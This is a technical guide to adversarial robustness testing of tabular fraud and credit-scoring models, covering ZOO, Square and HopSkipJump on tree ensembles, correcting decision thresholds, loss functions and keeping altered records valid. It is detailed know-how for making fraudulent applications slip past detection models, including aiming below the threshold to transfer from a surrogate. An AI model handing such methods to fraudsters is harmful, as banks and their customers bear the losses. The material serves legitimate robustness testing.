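```

The code assumes that the classifier object also uses τ, since otherwise ART may classify the starting record differently. It stops with an error if no application is still accepted after the copying. A tester should also check relationship rules, because copying values between applicants can break them. Cartella and colleagues also changed the starting point for both attacks, but don't describe how.

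ART also includes SignOPTAttack, another decision-based attack. It measures how far a record must be moved in a given direction before the model's decision changes, and searches for the direction with the shortest distance. That distance often changes gradually with direction, even where the model's score is flat, so the attack can work on trees. Its default limit is 20,000 queries.

### Square: random search at the edge of the budget

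Square uses scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. It makes a random change and keeps it if the score moves the right way. Each change goes to the limit of the budget. According to *Square Attack*, some earlier black-box attacks relied on the observation that successful perturbations lie at the corners of the permitted region, where every value has moved by exactly +ε or −ε.

A flat record has no square patches to change, so a version for tables has to pick a random group of columns instead:

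1. Set every changeable column to its original value plus or minus ε, with a random sign for each.
2. Pick a random group of columns, perhaps half of them at first and fewer later on.
3. Draw new signs for that group and query the model.
4. Keep the new signs if the risk score fell. Return to step 2 until the score is at or below τ or the queries run out.

Large jumps work well against tree ensembles. If a column's value is 0.05 away from a cut, a change of 0.3 in the right direction will cross it, even if the cut's location is unknown. However, Square does not minimize the change. Nearly every column ends up at its limit, including columns that contribute nothing, so the altered application would look odd to anyone who read it. After the attack, a tester can return columns to their original values one at a time and keep each reversal that leaves the attack successful.

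### ZOO: why a small step finds no gradient in a tree

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, tries to recover a gradient from scores alone. *ZOO* (2017) introduced it as an attack on neural networks and tested it on three image data sets. The formula, as given in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), compares the output F on both sides of the current value of column i:

ĝᵢ = [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

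Here h is a small step, and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i, so only column i changes. ZOO picks columns, estimates their slopes and adjusts them, balancing distance from the original row against a loss based on the model's scores. On a neural network, a tiny h gives an accurate slope because the output changes smoothly.

On a tree, a tiny h usually makes ZOO's estimated gradient zero. Suppose a tree splits on income at 30,000, an applicant earns 30,500, and incomes have a standard deviation of 10,000. In z-scored units, the applicant is 0.05 from the split. ART's default `variable_h = 0.0001` corresponds to an income difference of 1, so ZOO compares the scores at 30,499 and 30,501. Both incomes fall in the same leaf, so their scores are identical and the estimated gradient is 0 / 0.0002 = 0. The distance term doesn't move the income either, because it is already at its minimum.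 ZOO therefore leaves the income unchanged, although lowering it by just over 500 would have changed the score.

An ensemble has more cuts than a single tree, but still far too few for ZOO. Two hundred trees of depth 6 contain at most 12,600 cuts. If spread evenly over 43 columns and four standard deviations, they would be about 0.014 apart. The chance that a cut lies within 0.0001 of a given value is then about 1.5%, so ZOO would on average get a non-zero estimate for fewer than one of the 43 columns.

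ART's demonstrations for tree models change the default step. The notebook *Adversarial-Robustness-Toolbox for scikit-learn DecisionTreeClassifier*, which attacks a bagged ensemble of trees despite its title, sets the step to 0.2 for flower measurements and 0.25 for handwritten digits. It also raises the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 and turns off image resizing. Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack*, a version of the attack that accepts data frames, uses a default step of 0.2.

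| Source of the setting | h | Income change tested | Crosses the cut 500 away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART default | 0.0001 | 1 | No |
| ART notebook, flower data; Holistic AI default | 0.2 | 2,000 | Yes |
| ART notebook, digits | 0.25 | 2,500 | Yes |

A larger h also causes problems. If the score jumps by 0.1 at the cut, the formula gives a slope of 0.5 with h = 0.1 and 0.25 with h = 0.2, so the size of the estimate is not very informative, though its sign is still useful. Jumps can also cancel. Suppose the risk score falls by 0.1 below 30,000 and also by 0.1 above 32,000. With h = 0.2, ZOO compares 28,500 with 32,500, finds equal scores and again estimates a gradient of zero, although a move in either direction would help the applicant. For an unscaled one-hot column that the trees cut at 0.5, even h = 0.25 is too small to cross the cut.

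So no single value is right for every column. A tester can run ZOO with several values, such as 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6, and keep the best result for each record, or use the trees to find how far each record is from the nearest cuts. A successful run on a smooth model does not replace this check. For example, Holistic AI's *Robustness of a binary classification Model*, a tutorial on census data, runs ZOO against logistic regression, whose score has a slope everywhere.

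### What happened when researchers compared the attacks on trees

The tree experiments by Rajhans and Khawarev show how misleading ZOO can be. The researchers trained random forests and XGBoost models on four security data sets, z-scored every column, and allowed changes of up to 0.3 standard deviations. Each test used 300 records for ZOO and Square and 120 for HopSkipJump. The figures are again Robustness Index values, so a value close to the model's ordinary accuracy means the attack had almost no effect.

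| Data set (columns) | Model | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | Square | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
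| | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

Square reduced the XGBoost phishing model's score to 0.362, although the model appeared almost perfectly robust when tested with ZOO. Over five random seeds, the average gap between the two attacks on XGBoost was between 0.53 and 0.58 on every data set, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035, so chance isn't a plausible explanation.

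A lack of queries doesn't explain why ZOO lost, either. It had 20 queries for each column plus another 20, which makes 980 for each record at each budget on the phishing data, compared with 150 for Square. Allowing up to 200 rounds instead of 20 didn't change its result on that XGBoost model. The table probably understates what HopSkipJump can do, because it ran for 8 rounds with 20 random changes each, while ART's defaults are 50 rounds starting with 100 changes.

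Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that ZOO's failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's stepped output, but their evidence doesn't quite establish this. They varied how many columns ZOO tested and how many rounds it ran, but not the finite-difference step, whose value they don't report. If the step was tiny, a larger one might have made the attack work. Unlike the original ZOO, their version also tests each column only in the upward direction. If a tree sends 1 to the right and everything below 1 to the left, a small decrease from 1 crosses the cut, but an upward test can never detect it.

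They also suggest that ZOO does better against random forests when there are fewer columns, citing its success on the 10-column data set. But the number of columns can't be the only factor, because the forest's index was even lower on HIKARI-2021, which has 83 columns.

Square's results also deserve less weight because none of the attacks had to produce feasible records. The study describes the phishing columns as having two or three possible values each. A change of 0.3 standard deviations can't move such a column to another legal value, so rounding would restore the original. The results show that tiny numerical changes can push inputs across XGBoost's split thresholds, but it is unknown how many of those changes a phisher could make to a real web page.

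A defence can appear to improve a model under one attack and worsen it under another. When Rajhans and Khawarev retrained the XGBoost phishing model with additional records that Square had altered, its index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO.

An attack that fails to change a model's decisions may still change the explanations that analysts see. The study tracked SHAP values, which divide a model's output among the input columns, and found that ZOO shifted them considerably even when XGBoost's prediction stayed the same. Under ZOO, explanations appeared less stable for XGBoost than for random forests on all four data sets. Under Square, this was true on only two, so the difference between the models is much less certain than the shift itself.

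### Why ZOO worked in an earlier study

Cartella and colleagues had already used ZOO successfully against XGBoost on the German Credit data after adapting the attack to the model's decision threshold. The two tests differed in at least two ways, so their results may not contradict each other.

The first is the budget. Original ZOO penalises distance but sets no limit on how far it can move a column. In the published example from the credit data, it switches the applicant's checking-account code completely. No attack could have made that switch under the security study's limit of 0.3 standard deviations.

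The finite-difference step may be the other reason. Cartella and colleagues don't report theirs, but ART's default of 0.0001 seems too small to find a switch between codes if the trees split halfway between 0 and 1. They may have used a much larger step, as ART's notebooks do, or their trees may have split right next to the observed values. Rerunning both experiments with several step sizes would show whether step size matters here. Until someone does, a failed ZOO attack on trees is only weak evidence of robustness, though a successful one is good evidence of a weakness.

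### A decision-based attack written for tables

Instead of repairing an image attack, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, designed a decision-based one for mixed columns. Kazoom withdrew the paper on 23 November 2025 with the comment "Paper revision", as its record page shows, so its results need particular caution. The method is still worth describing, because it treats a category as a single unit throughout the search:

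1. **Ranking.** SHAP values show which columns influence the model most, and the attack picks those columns more often.
2. **Expansion.** The attack adds random noise to numeric columns, returning any illegal value to the permitted range, and swaps categories for other legal categories. It makes larger and larger changes until the model's decision flips.
3. **Binary search.** It narrows the gap between the last record with the old decision and the first with the new one.
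4. **Shrinking.** It moves the most heavily changed column back towards its original value, keeps the move if the new decision survives, and goes on to other columns.

An attack that starts from the original record and works outwards does not need a starting record from the other class. Shrinking the changes one column at a time should also alter fewer columns than HopSkipJump, which blends two whole records.

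Kazoom and colleagues report success rates of 95% to 100% for eight models on five data sets, including 95.8% for XGBoost on credit card applications, with at most ten iterations per record. Even without the withdrawal, these numbers would be hard to interpret. The paper reports accuracy, success rates and iterations, but not how large the changes were or how many records passed the validity rules. The attack also uses SHAP values, which are normally computed from a model's scores, although it is supposed to need only the model's decisions. Computing SHAP values takes many queries, which the iteration count doesn't include.

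Two of the data sets are also poor tests because altering an input can change the correct answer, so a model that changes its answer may be right. One describes weights on a balance, where moving a weight can tip the balance, and the other describes finished games of tic-tac-toe, where changing a square can change who won. Before fine-tuning, the language model RoBERTa was correct on only 22% of the tic-tac-toe games, so attacking it at that stage proves little.

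### Which attacks to use

Some ART attacks don't make sense for tabular data because they rely on image operations. AdversarialPatch learns a patch to place on an image, SpatialTransformation rotates and shifts the image, and CompositeAdversarialAttackPyTorch changes its hue, brightness and contrast. In the table below, "transfers" means the search itself works on records. Every attack still needs the right decision threshold and a check that its results are feasible.

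| Attack | Needs from the model | Neural network on a table | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD | Gradient | Transfers, if the steps can cover each column's budget | Needs a surrogate |
| Carlini-Wagner | Gradient | Transfers; the L0 version limits how many columns change | Needs a surrogate |
| BoundaryAttack, HopSkipJump | Decisions | Transfers, with a real record as the starting point | Transfers, with a real record as the starting point |
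| SignOPTAttack | Decisions | Transfers, with many queries | Transfers, with many queries |
| SquareAttack | Scores | Needs random groups of columns in place of squares | Needs the same change and code outside ART |
| ZooAttack | Scores | Transfers with resizing off and fewer parallel updates | Also needs a much larger finite-difference step |
| DecisionTreeAttack | The tree's cuts | Doesn't apply | Needs new code for anything beyond a single tree |
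| SimBA and GeoDA with wave patterns | Scores (SimBA) or decisions (GeoDA) | No tabular meaning | No tabular meaning |
| Wasserstein with its default pixel distances | Gradient | No tabular meaning | No tabular meaning |
| AdversarialPatch, SpatialTransformation, CompositeAdversarialAttackPyTorch | An image classifier | No tabular meaning | No tabular meaning |

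## The decision threshold in the stopping rule and the loss

Even an attack that searches tabular data well needs a correct test for success. For a fraud or credit model, success means bringing the score down to the operator's threshold τ, but most toolkit attacks test against 0.5. Using the wrong threshold affects the stopping rule and, in some attacks, the loss function that guides the search.

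### Why the threshold is often far below 0.5

A model trained on rare events gives low scores because high scores would usually be wrong. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a certain pattern is 100 times as common among frauds as among genuine payments. The odds that a payment with this pattern is fraudulent are then 100 to 999, a probability of about 0.09. An accurate model should return that score, and a bank using a threshold of 0.5 would let the payment through, even though it is about 90 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average payment.

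Costs can lower the threshold further. If missing a fraud costs M and a false alarm costs A, flagging a payment with fraud probability p pays off when p·M > (1 − p)·A, which gives a threshold of A / (A + M). With M = 200 and A = 10, the threshold is about 0.048. A threshold of 0.192 makes sense if a miss costs about 4.2 times as much as a false alarm.

Cartella and colleagues didn't set their threshold from costs. They chose the value that maximised the F2 score on validation data, F2 = 5PR / (4P + R). Here R is recall, the share of risky applications that the model flags, and P is precision, the share of flagged applications that are risky. F2 gives recall more weight than precision. The F2 values below follow from their precision and recall:

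| Threshold | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning (0.5) | 75.7% | 66.6% | 38.1% | 0.42 |
| After tuning (0.192) | 60.0% | 42.6% | 95.2% | 0.76 |

Accuracy fell, but the model detected far more of the risky applications. German Credit is only mildly imbalanced, with 300 of its 1,000 applications counted as risky. The gap between τ and 0.5 is often wider on real fraud data.

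These percentages are consistent with 42 of the 140 validation applications being risky. The model flagged 16 of these 42 at a threshold of 0.5 and 40 at 0.192, so 24 of the risky applications that the tuned system caught had scores between the two thresholds. An attack that tests at 0.5 would wrongly treat all 24 as accepted before changing anything.

### What happens when an attack tests at 0.5

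The application from the earlier example, with a risk score of 0.275, falls in this gap. The bank rejects it, but a test at 0.5 counts it as accepted. What happens next depends on the attack and its settings.

Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump*, a version of HopSkipJump for data frames, has two modes. In targeted mode, the user names the decision the attack should reach, here acceptance. Because this target already matches the model's label for the original record, the code returns the record unchanged. In untargeted mode, the attack looks for any decision other than the model's current one. The current label is "accept", so the attack searches for and returns a record with a risk score above 0.5, although the applicant wanted a lower score than the original.

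If an application starts at 0.7, the attack lowers its score, but not far enough. BoundaryAttack and HopSkipJump move toward the original record for as long as the result passes the success test, so on a model with a smooth output they finish just below 0.5, perhaps at 0.49, and the bank still rejects the application. More rounds don't help, because they only bring the record closer to the wrong boundary. With a tree ensemble, the score may jump from 0.52 to 0.15, so an attack can occasionally succeed by luck.

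The model looks fragile if the tester counts successes with a threshold of 0.5, which gives a high success rate and very small changes, but robust if the tester uses τ, which gives a success rate near zero. Neither result is much evidence of how robust the model is, because the attack did not target the boundary that the bank uses.

### Passing τ into every success test

Cartella and colleagues ran into this problem when the unmodified ART attacks produced no real successes. They changed BoundaryAttack, HopSkipJump and ZOO to accept τ as an input and to use it whenever the attack evaluates the model's decision. Correcting the final check alone is not enough, because each attack tests for success at several points:

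| Attack | Where a success test affects the search |
|---|---|
| BoundaryAttack | Choosing the starting record; keeping or discarding each sideways move and each move towards the original |
| HopSkipJump | Labelling the original and the starting record; each midpoint of the binary search; the replies used to estimate a direction; the size of the next step |
| ZOO | Saving the best record so far; raising or lowering the weight on the loss |

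Correcting the threshold in only part of an attack can disable it. If HopSkipJump's binary search uses 0.192 but its direction estimate still uses 0.5, the search places the record at a score of about 0.19. Small random changes leave the score well below 0.5, so every reply is +1. When all replies are the same, Holistic AI's code averages the random changes, which gives a random direction.

For decision-based attacks, a tester may not need to edit any of these places. Holistic AI's HopSkipJump takes a prediction function as an argument and uses it for every test. If the function returns 1 when the score exceeds τ and 0 otherwise, every test uses the right threshold. This is not enough for ZOO, because its loss depends on the scores themselves.

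### The two losses for ZOO

ZOO looks for an altered record x̃ that minimises the sum of a distance and a loss:

```
‖x̃ − x‖₂² + r · f(x̃)
```

The first term is the squared L2 norm of the change. The second is a loss f that should stay positive until the attack succeeds, multiplied by a weight r. With p₁ as the probability of fraud (or of a risky loan), p₀ = 1 − p₁, and a margin ν that is zero or more, the standard loss for two classes is:

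```
f = max(log p₁ − log p₀, −ν)
```

*ZOO* adapted this formula from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a network's logits, the raw class outputs that the network turns into probabilities. A black-box attacker can't see the logits, so ZOO uses logarithms of the probabilities instead. The logarithms matter because well-trained networks often give one class nearly all the probability. Lowering p₁ from 0.999 to 0.99 is a change of only 0.009, but it lowers log p₁ − log p₀ from 6.9 to 4.6.

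With ν = 0, the standard loss reaches its minimum of 0 once p₁ is no greater than p₀, at a score of 0.5. For the application at 0.275, log 0.275 − log 0.725 is −0.97, so the loss is already 0, and the distance is also 0 because the record hasn't changed. The unaltered application is therefore the best solution to ZOO's problem, and any change increases the total.

Cartella and colleagues replaced the loss with one that contains τ:

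```
f = max(p₁ − τ, −ν)
```

For a score of 0.275, the loss is 0.275 − 0.192 = 0.083, so lowering the score now lowers the loss. For a score of 0.127, the difference is −0.065 and the loss is 0, as it should be for an accepted application.

Both the loss and the success test have to change. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.zeroth_order_optimization*, a tabular version of ZOO, starts r, the weight on the loss, at 0.001 and multiplies it by ten after each failed round. If a tester corrected only the success test, the application at 0.275 would fail every round and r would keep rising. But the loss would still be 0, so raising r would give the search nothing to follow.

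The size of r matters with the corrected loss too. If the one-hot columns are unscaled, switching the checking-account status, as ZOO did in the published example, has a squared distance of 2. Leaving the application unchanged gives a total of 0.083r, so the switch is the better solution only if r exceeds about 24. ART's ZooAttack also starts r at 0.001 (`initial_const`), but by default it runs only one round (`binary_search_steps = 1`), so r never rises. With Holistic AI's default of ten rounds, r would reach 100 in the sixth. A tester using ART should raise one or both settings before concluding that a category can't be switched.

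Because the replacement loss drops the logarithms, it gives a weak signal for records that the model is almost certain about. When the score falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the loss falls only from 0.807 to 0.798. This probably matters little on imbalanced data, where few scores come close to 1, but it could matter for a model trained on artificially balanced classes.

### What the margin ν does

With ν = 0, the loss stops falling at the boundary, so it doesn't guide the search any further. A positive ν moves that point into the accepted region. In the replacement loss, ν = 0.05 keeps the loss falling until the score reaches 0.142. *ZOO* recommends a positive margin mainly for transfer attacks.

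Setting ν above τ has no effect, because the score can't go below 0 and so p₁ − τ can't go below −τ, which is −0.192 here. If a tester sets ν to 0.3, the formula becomes max(p₁ − 0.192, −0.3), and the first term is always larger. With no floor from ν, ZOO keeps making larger changes to lower the score long after the bank would have accepted the application. A tester who copies a margin of 1 or 5 from an image experiment will get this behaviour without any warning.

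A margin can also move the minimum of the standard loss to τ. At τ = 0.192, log p₁ − log p₀ equals −1.437, so setting ν to 1.437 makes the loss stop falling at exactly that score. Holistic AI's version uses probabilities without logarithms. Its loss is max(p₁ − p₀ + confidence, 0), and setting the margin, `confidence`, to 1 − 2τ = 0.616 has the same effect.

Setting the margin this way corrects the threshold only in the loss. Holistic AI's code ignores the margin when it tests for success, and saves the closest record whose most probable class has changed. For the application at 0.275, that record is the original, at distance 0. The search may later find a record with a score of 0.15, but the code won't save it because it is further from the original.

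### Wrapping the model to leave the attack unchanged

A tester can change the scores the attack receives instead of editing the attack itself. The adjusted score q should rise whenever p rises, stay between 0 and 1, and equal 0.5 exactly where p equals τ. The method below follows from the formulas. Cartella and colleagues edited the attacks instead, so their experiments don't test it.

The log-odds of a score are logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). They are negative below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and positive above it. Subtracting logit τ makes them zero at τ instead. The sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ), turns log-odds back into a probability:

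```
q = σ(logit p − logit τ)
  = p(1 − τ) / [p(1 − τ) + (1 − p)τ]
```

The second line avoids logarithms, so it also works for scores of exactly 0 or 1. With τ = 0.192, the formula multiplies the odds of the risky class by 0.808 / 0.192, or about 4.2.

ZOO's standard loss on the wrapped model is max(log q − log(1 − q), −ν). The first term is the logit of q, which by construction equals logit p − logit τ. With ν = 0, the loss is therefore 0 when logit p ≤ logit τ, or equivalently when p ≤ τ, since the logit increases with p. The replacement loss is 0 for exactly the same records.

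| Score p | Bank's decision | Standard loss on p | Replacement loss | Wrapped score q | Standard loss on q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | Reject | 0.405 | 0.408 | 0.86 | 1.843 |
| 0.275 | Reject | 0 | 0.083 | 0.61 | 0.468 |
| 0.192 | Accept | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.127 | Accept | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

The success regions match, but the losses differ in size. At a score of 0.275, the wrapped loss is more than five times the replacement loss, so the checking-account switch becomes worthwhile at r = 4.3 rather than 24. The two methods may find different records, especially if the attack tries only a few values of r. The wrapped loss also keeps the logarithms and responds better to changes in very high scores. A margin works differently too, because log-odds have no lower limit. A margin of 1 on the wrapped loss corresponds to a score of about 0.08, so it can still take effect.

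In ART, the wrapper takes a few lines:

```
def wrapped(x):
    p = model.predict_proba(x)[:, 1]
    a, b = p * (1 - tau), (1 - p) * tau
    q = a / (a + b)
    return np.column_stack([1 - q, q])

classifier = BlackBoxClassifier(wrapped, input_shape=(61,),
                                nb_classes=2)
```

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox demonstration notebook *ART BlackBox Classifier* uses the same class to attack a model on a remote IBM service. HopSkipJump gets only predictions from that service. Here it would get only wrapped predictions, so none of its internal tests could use the wrong threshold. HopSkipJump would work equally well with a function that returns only 0 or 1, but ZOO would not, because such a function doesn't show changes in score unless they change the decision.

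The wrapper doesn't smooth a tree ensemble's output, so ZOO still needs a large finite-difference step.

Tree ensembles are worth checking for ties, because many records can share a score and the tuned τ may equal that score. A record that scores exactly τ gets q = 0.5, so a tiny rounding error can decide its class. Setting the wrapper's τ halfway between that score and the next higher one removes the problem without changing any decision on the observed scores.

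Gradient attacks on a neural network can't use BlackBoxClassifier because it provides no gradients. The tester can instead add −logit τ, here 1.437, to the bias of the output for the risky class, since a network with two logits z₀ and z₁ has log-odds z₁ − z₀. This gives exactly the same q and keeps the gradients available.

Two checks catch most mistakes. Before the attack, the tester should confirm that every record in the batch has a wrapped score above 0.5, because the attack will treat any other record as successful from the start. After the attack, the tester should score the altered records with the original model, not the wrapper, and compare the results with τ.

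### Loss functions that need more than two classes

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, starting at twice the budget and halving the step when progress stalls. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced it together with a new loss, the difference-of-logits ratio. If z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ are the logits in descending order, the loss is:

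```
DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)
```

A fraud model has two classes, so there is no third-largest logit. Code that tries to read one will typically stop with an indexing error. The targeted version also uses the fourth-largest logit, so it needs at least four classes.

Using the second-largest logit in the denominator doesn't solve the problem, because the loss is then flat on both sides of the decision boundary and PGD has no gradient to follow. The numerator and denominator are equal while the model is right, so the loss stays at −1 until the prediction flips and then stays at +1.

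No other loss with the same invariances would work on two classes either. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that is unchanged by adding a constant to all the logits or multiplying them all by a positive number, because neither operation changes a decision made by picking the highest score. With two logits, the first requirement means that the loss can depend only on the difference z₁ − z₀. The second means that it can depend only on the sign of that difference, so the loss is a step function.

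They wanted this property because the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss for PGD, can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero when a network is almost certain of the correct class. On one image classifier, Croce and Hein found that nearly all gradient entries were zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the classifier's decisions, made the attack much stronger.

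For two classes, a simple alternative is the difference between the logits, without a denominator. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for another attack library, runs PGD with this loss and reduces the model's accuracy to 0.00. The difference is still sensitive to the scale of the logits, but it doesn't flatten out as the model becomes more certain. An attack on a risky record at the real threshold maximises logit(τ) − (z₁ − z₀), which becomes positive when the score falls below τ.

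With two classes, the choice between cross-entropy and the plain difference z₁ − z₀ matters less than it does for images. Cross-entropy depends only on that difference, so the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. PGD uses the sign of the gradient under an L-infinity budget and usually rescales the gradient under an L2 budget, so the length has no effect unless it rounds to zero. The two losses should then give the same path from the same starting point. With more classes, cross-entropy combines the gradients of all the competing classes, and the paths can differ.

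Because of that difference, a bank shouldn't expect changing the loss on a two-class model to lower accuracy under attack by about five points, as it did on image models, unless the model's cross-entropy gradients have vanished. Across 43 image models, Croce and Hein found that average accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the plain difference and 48.53% with the ratio.

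In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), AutoProjectedGradientDescent has a `loss_type` setting, and "cross_entropy" is the safe choice for two classes. The ART reference lists the ratio version among AutoAttack's standard attacks, so a tester with two-class data should supply a list of attacks without it. Omitting it doesn't weaken the suite, because that attack contributes nothing on two classes.

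### Only one direction of error may matter

A two-class model can wrongly accept a fraud or wrongly flag a genuine payment, and a fraudster gains only from the first mistake. Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 genuine payments and 20 frauds that the system would otherwise catch. The attack makes the system flag 900 of the genuine payments but accept only 2 of the frauds. The overall success rate is 88%, but the success rate on frauds is 10%. A low τ makes this distortion easy to produce, because many genuine payments may already score just below the threshold.

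Cartella and colleagues attacked only the fraudulent records that their model had correctly detected. A tester can select them like this, where `risk` returns the original model's scores:

```
caught = (risk(X_test) > tau) & (y_test == 1)
x = X_test[caught]
```

The `targeted` setting can still reverse the direction of the attack. In ART, it is True by default for BoundaryAttack and False for HopSkipJump and ZooAttack. In a targeted attack, `y` contains the desired labels, so they should all be 0, for acceptance. If the tester passes the true labels instead, the attack aims for "fraud", the decision the system has already made.

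PGD has a related problem when the user leaves out the labels, because ART then uses the model's own predictions as labels. Without the wrapper, an application at 0.275 gets the label "accept", and PGD moves it away from acceptance by raising the risk score. Supplying the true labels or adjusting the output bias prevents this. Leaving out the labels is worse in Holistic AI's ZOO, because the code uses the predicted probabilities instead of definite labels, which changes the loss itself.

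Some attackers want the opposite error. Someone trying to overwhelm a bank's investigators might want genuine payments flagged. This attack needs a separate test on genuine records, with max(τ − p₁, −ν) as the loss and its own success rate.

### Aiming below the threshold

An attack that stops exactly at τ can fail when the attacker is working on a surrogate, because the bank's real model may score the application slightly higher. The altered application's score of 0.127 is 0.065 below the threshold. If the real model scores it 0.07 higher than the surrogate does, the result is 0.197 and the bank still rejects it. After their production test, Cartella and colleagues proposed a lower target threshold, which leaves room for such differences.

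With the wrapper, the tester only has to replace τ with a lower target, such as 0.10. The application at 0.127 then has a wrapped score of 0.57, so the attack continues. In theory, a margin has the same effect, with ν = 0.092 in the replacement loss or 0.76 in the wrapped loss. But in code such as Holistic AI's, the success test ignores the margin, so lowering the target is more reliable because it changes both the loss and the test.

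How far to lower the target depends on how much the surrogate and the real system disagree. If the tester can see both sets of scores, the differences on ordinary frauds give a first estimate, though it will probably be too small because an attack tends to find records on which the surrogate is wrong. Running the attack with several targets, such as 0.19, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, shows how many more records the real system accepts as the target falls and how much larger the changes become.

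The real system may also have more than one threshold. Cartella and colleagues note that fraud systems often send risky transactions to a person for inspection. Suppose a bank automatically accepts payments that score below 0.10, reviews those between 0.10 and 0.40, and blocks the rest. An attack that lowers a payment's score from 0.60 to 0.30 then gets it reviewed instead of blocked, but not accepted. To test for automatic acceptance, τ should be 0.10.

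## Keeping perturbed records valid

An attack that uses the right threshold can still return an application that nobody could submit. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unrestricted HopSkipJump attack wrote values as high as 247,739 into the categorical column State. A tester can prevent this by correcting the record, recomputing some columns from others, penalising broken rules or searching only among legal values. None of these methods handles every kind of rule, and a careless implementation of any of them can weaken the attack and make a model look more robust than it is.

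### The rules a record must meet

In the table below, x is the original record, x̃ is the altered one, and z₁ to z_K are the columns of a one-hot group.

| Rule | Formal version | Example from a loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Type | x̃ᵢ is a whole number, a yes/no value or a listed category | The number of dependants is 2, not 2.1 |
| Range | lowᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ highᵢ | The loan amount is within the lender's limits |
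| One-hot consistency | Every z is 0 or 1, and z₁ + … + z_K = 1 | The applicant has exactly one checking-account code |
| Editability | x̃ᵢ = xᵢ for every column the attacker can't edit | Past borrowing stays the same |
| Relationship | A formula or inequality links several columns | Open accounts ≤ total accounts |

Which columns can be edited depends on the attacker as well as on the table. An application with a different credit history is a valid record, but the applicant can't edit the credit bureau's files. A dishonest bank employee might be able to, so a test of insider fraud would need a different list of fixed columns.

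Type, range and one-hot rules usually follow from how the data were prepared, but relationships between columns take more work to find. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) listed 94 range rules, 19 uneditable columns and 10 relationships, 7 of them non-linear, for a table of Lending Club loans. They listed 360 relationships for CTU-13, a table of network traffic. Their rule language also lets a rule refer to the original record, so a tester can require that a value never falls below its original value.

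Many attacks cover only part of this list. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, counts 13 studies that handle editability, structure and relationships together, and another ten that handle only structure or only relationships.

### Type corrections and the editability vector

The simplest method replaces each illegal value with a nearby legal one. Cartella and colleagues added these corrections to ZOO, BoundaryAttack and HopSkipJump, which apply them whenever they modify a candidate record:

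| Column type | Corrected value |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0 if x ≤ 0.5, otherwise 1 |
| Whole number | round(x) |
| Whole number that can't be negative | round(x) if x ≥ 0, otherwise 0 |
| Decimal number that can't be negative | x if x ≥ 0, otherwise 0 |
| One-hot group | 1 for the largest entry, 0 for the others |

An age of 41.37 becomes 41, and the checking-account values (0.2, 0.7, 0, 0.4) become (0, 1, 0, 0). The list contains no upper limits, so a tester also needs to clip each column with min(max(x, low), high).

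Cartella and colleagues enforce editability with a vector e of ones and zeros, which works like the toolkit masks described earlier. Column by column, the corrected record is:

```
x̃ ← e · x̃ + (1 − e) · x
```

For German Credit, the researchers fixed the applicant's age, credit history, personal status and sex, and other debtors or guarantors. All the one-hot columns for a categorical feature need the same entry in e. Otherwise, an attack might raise the new code but not lower the old one. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake by marking each original column as editable or not, then applying that choice to every column derived from it.

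Corrections have to be made in the original units. With a mean age of 35 and a standard deviation of 10, an age of 41.37 becomes 0.637 after z-score scaling. Rounding the scaled value gives 1, which means 45 years, and the attack could produce only ages of 25, 35, 45 and so on. The right order is to undo the scaling, round to 41, and scale again to 0.6.

One-hot groups have the same problem if the tester has z-scored them. Suppose half of all applicants have one code and 1% have another, and the attack produces unscaled values of 0.8 for the common code and 0.2 for the rare one. The scaled values are 0.6 and 1.9, so taking the largest scaled entry would select the rare code.

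Rounding after every step can also cancel the attack's progress. If PGD takes a step of 0.1 from (1, 0, 0, 0), the result is at best (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), and keeping the largest entry restores (1, 0, 0, 0). The next step starts from the same place, so taking more steps doesn't help. The same thing happens with whole numbers when each step changes the value by less than half a unit.

This seems to have happened in FraudBench. Zeng and colleagues keep the largest one-hot entry after each attack step, with a budget of 0.1. If their one-hot columns hold plain zeros and ones, as their description suggests, this budget is too small to switch a category, like the budget of 0.3 discussed earlier. The attack must then have succeeded only by changing numeric columns, even though a real fraudster might well be able to use a different type of card.

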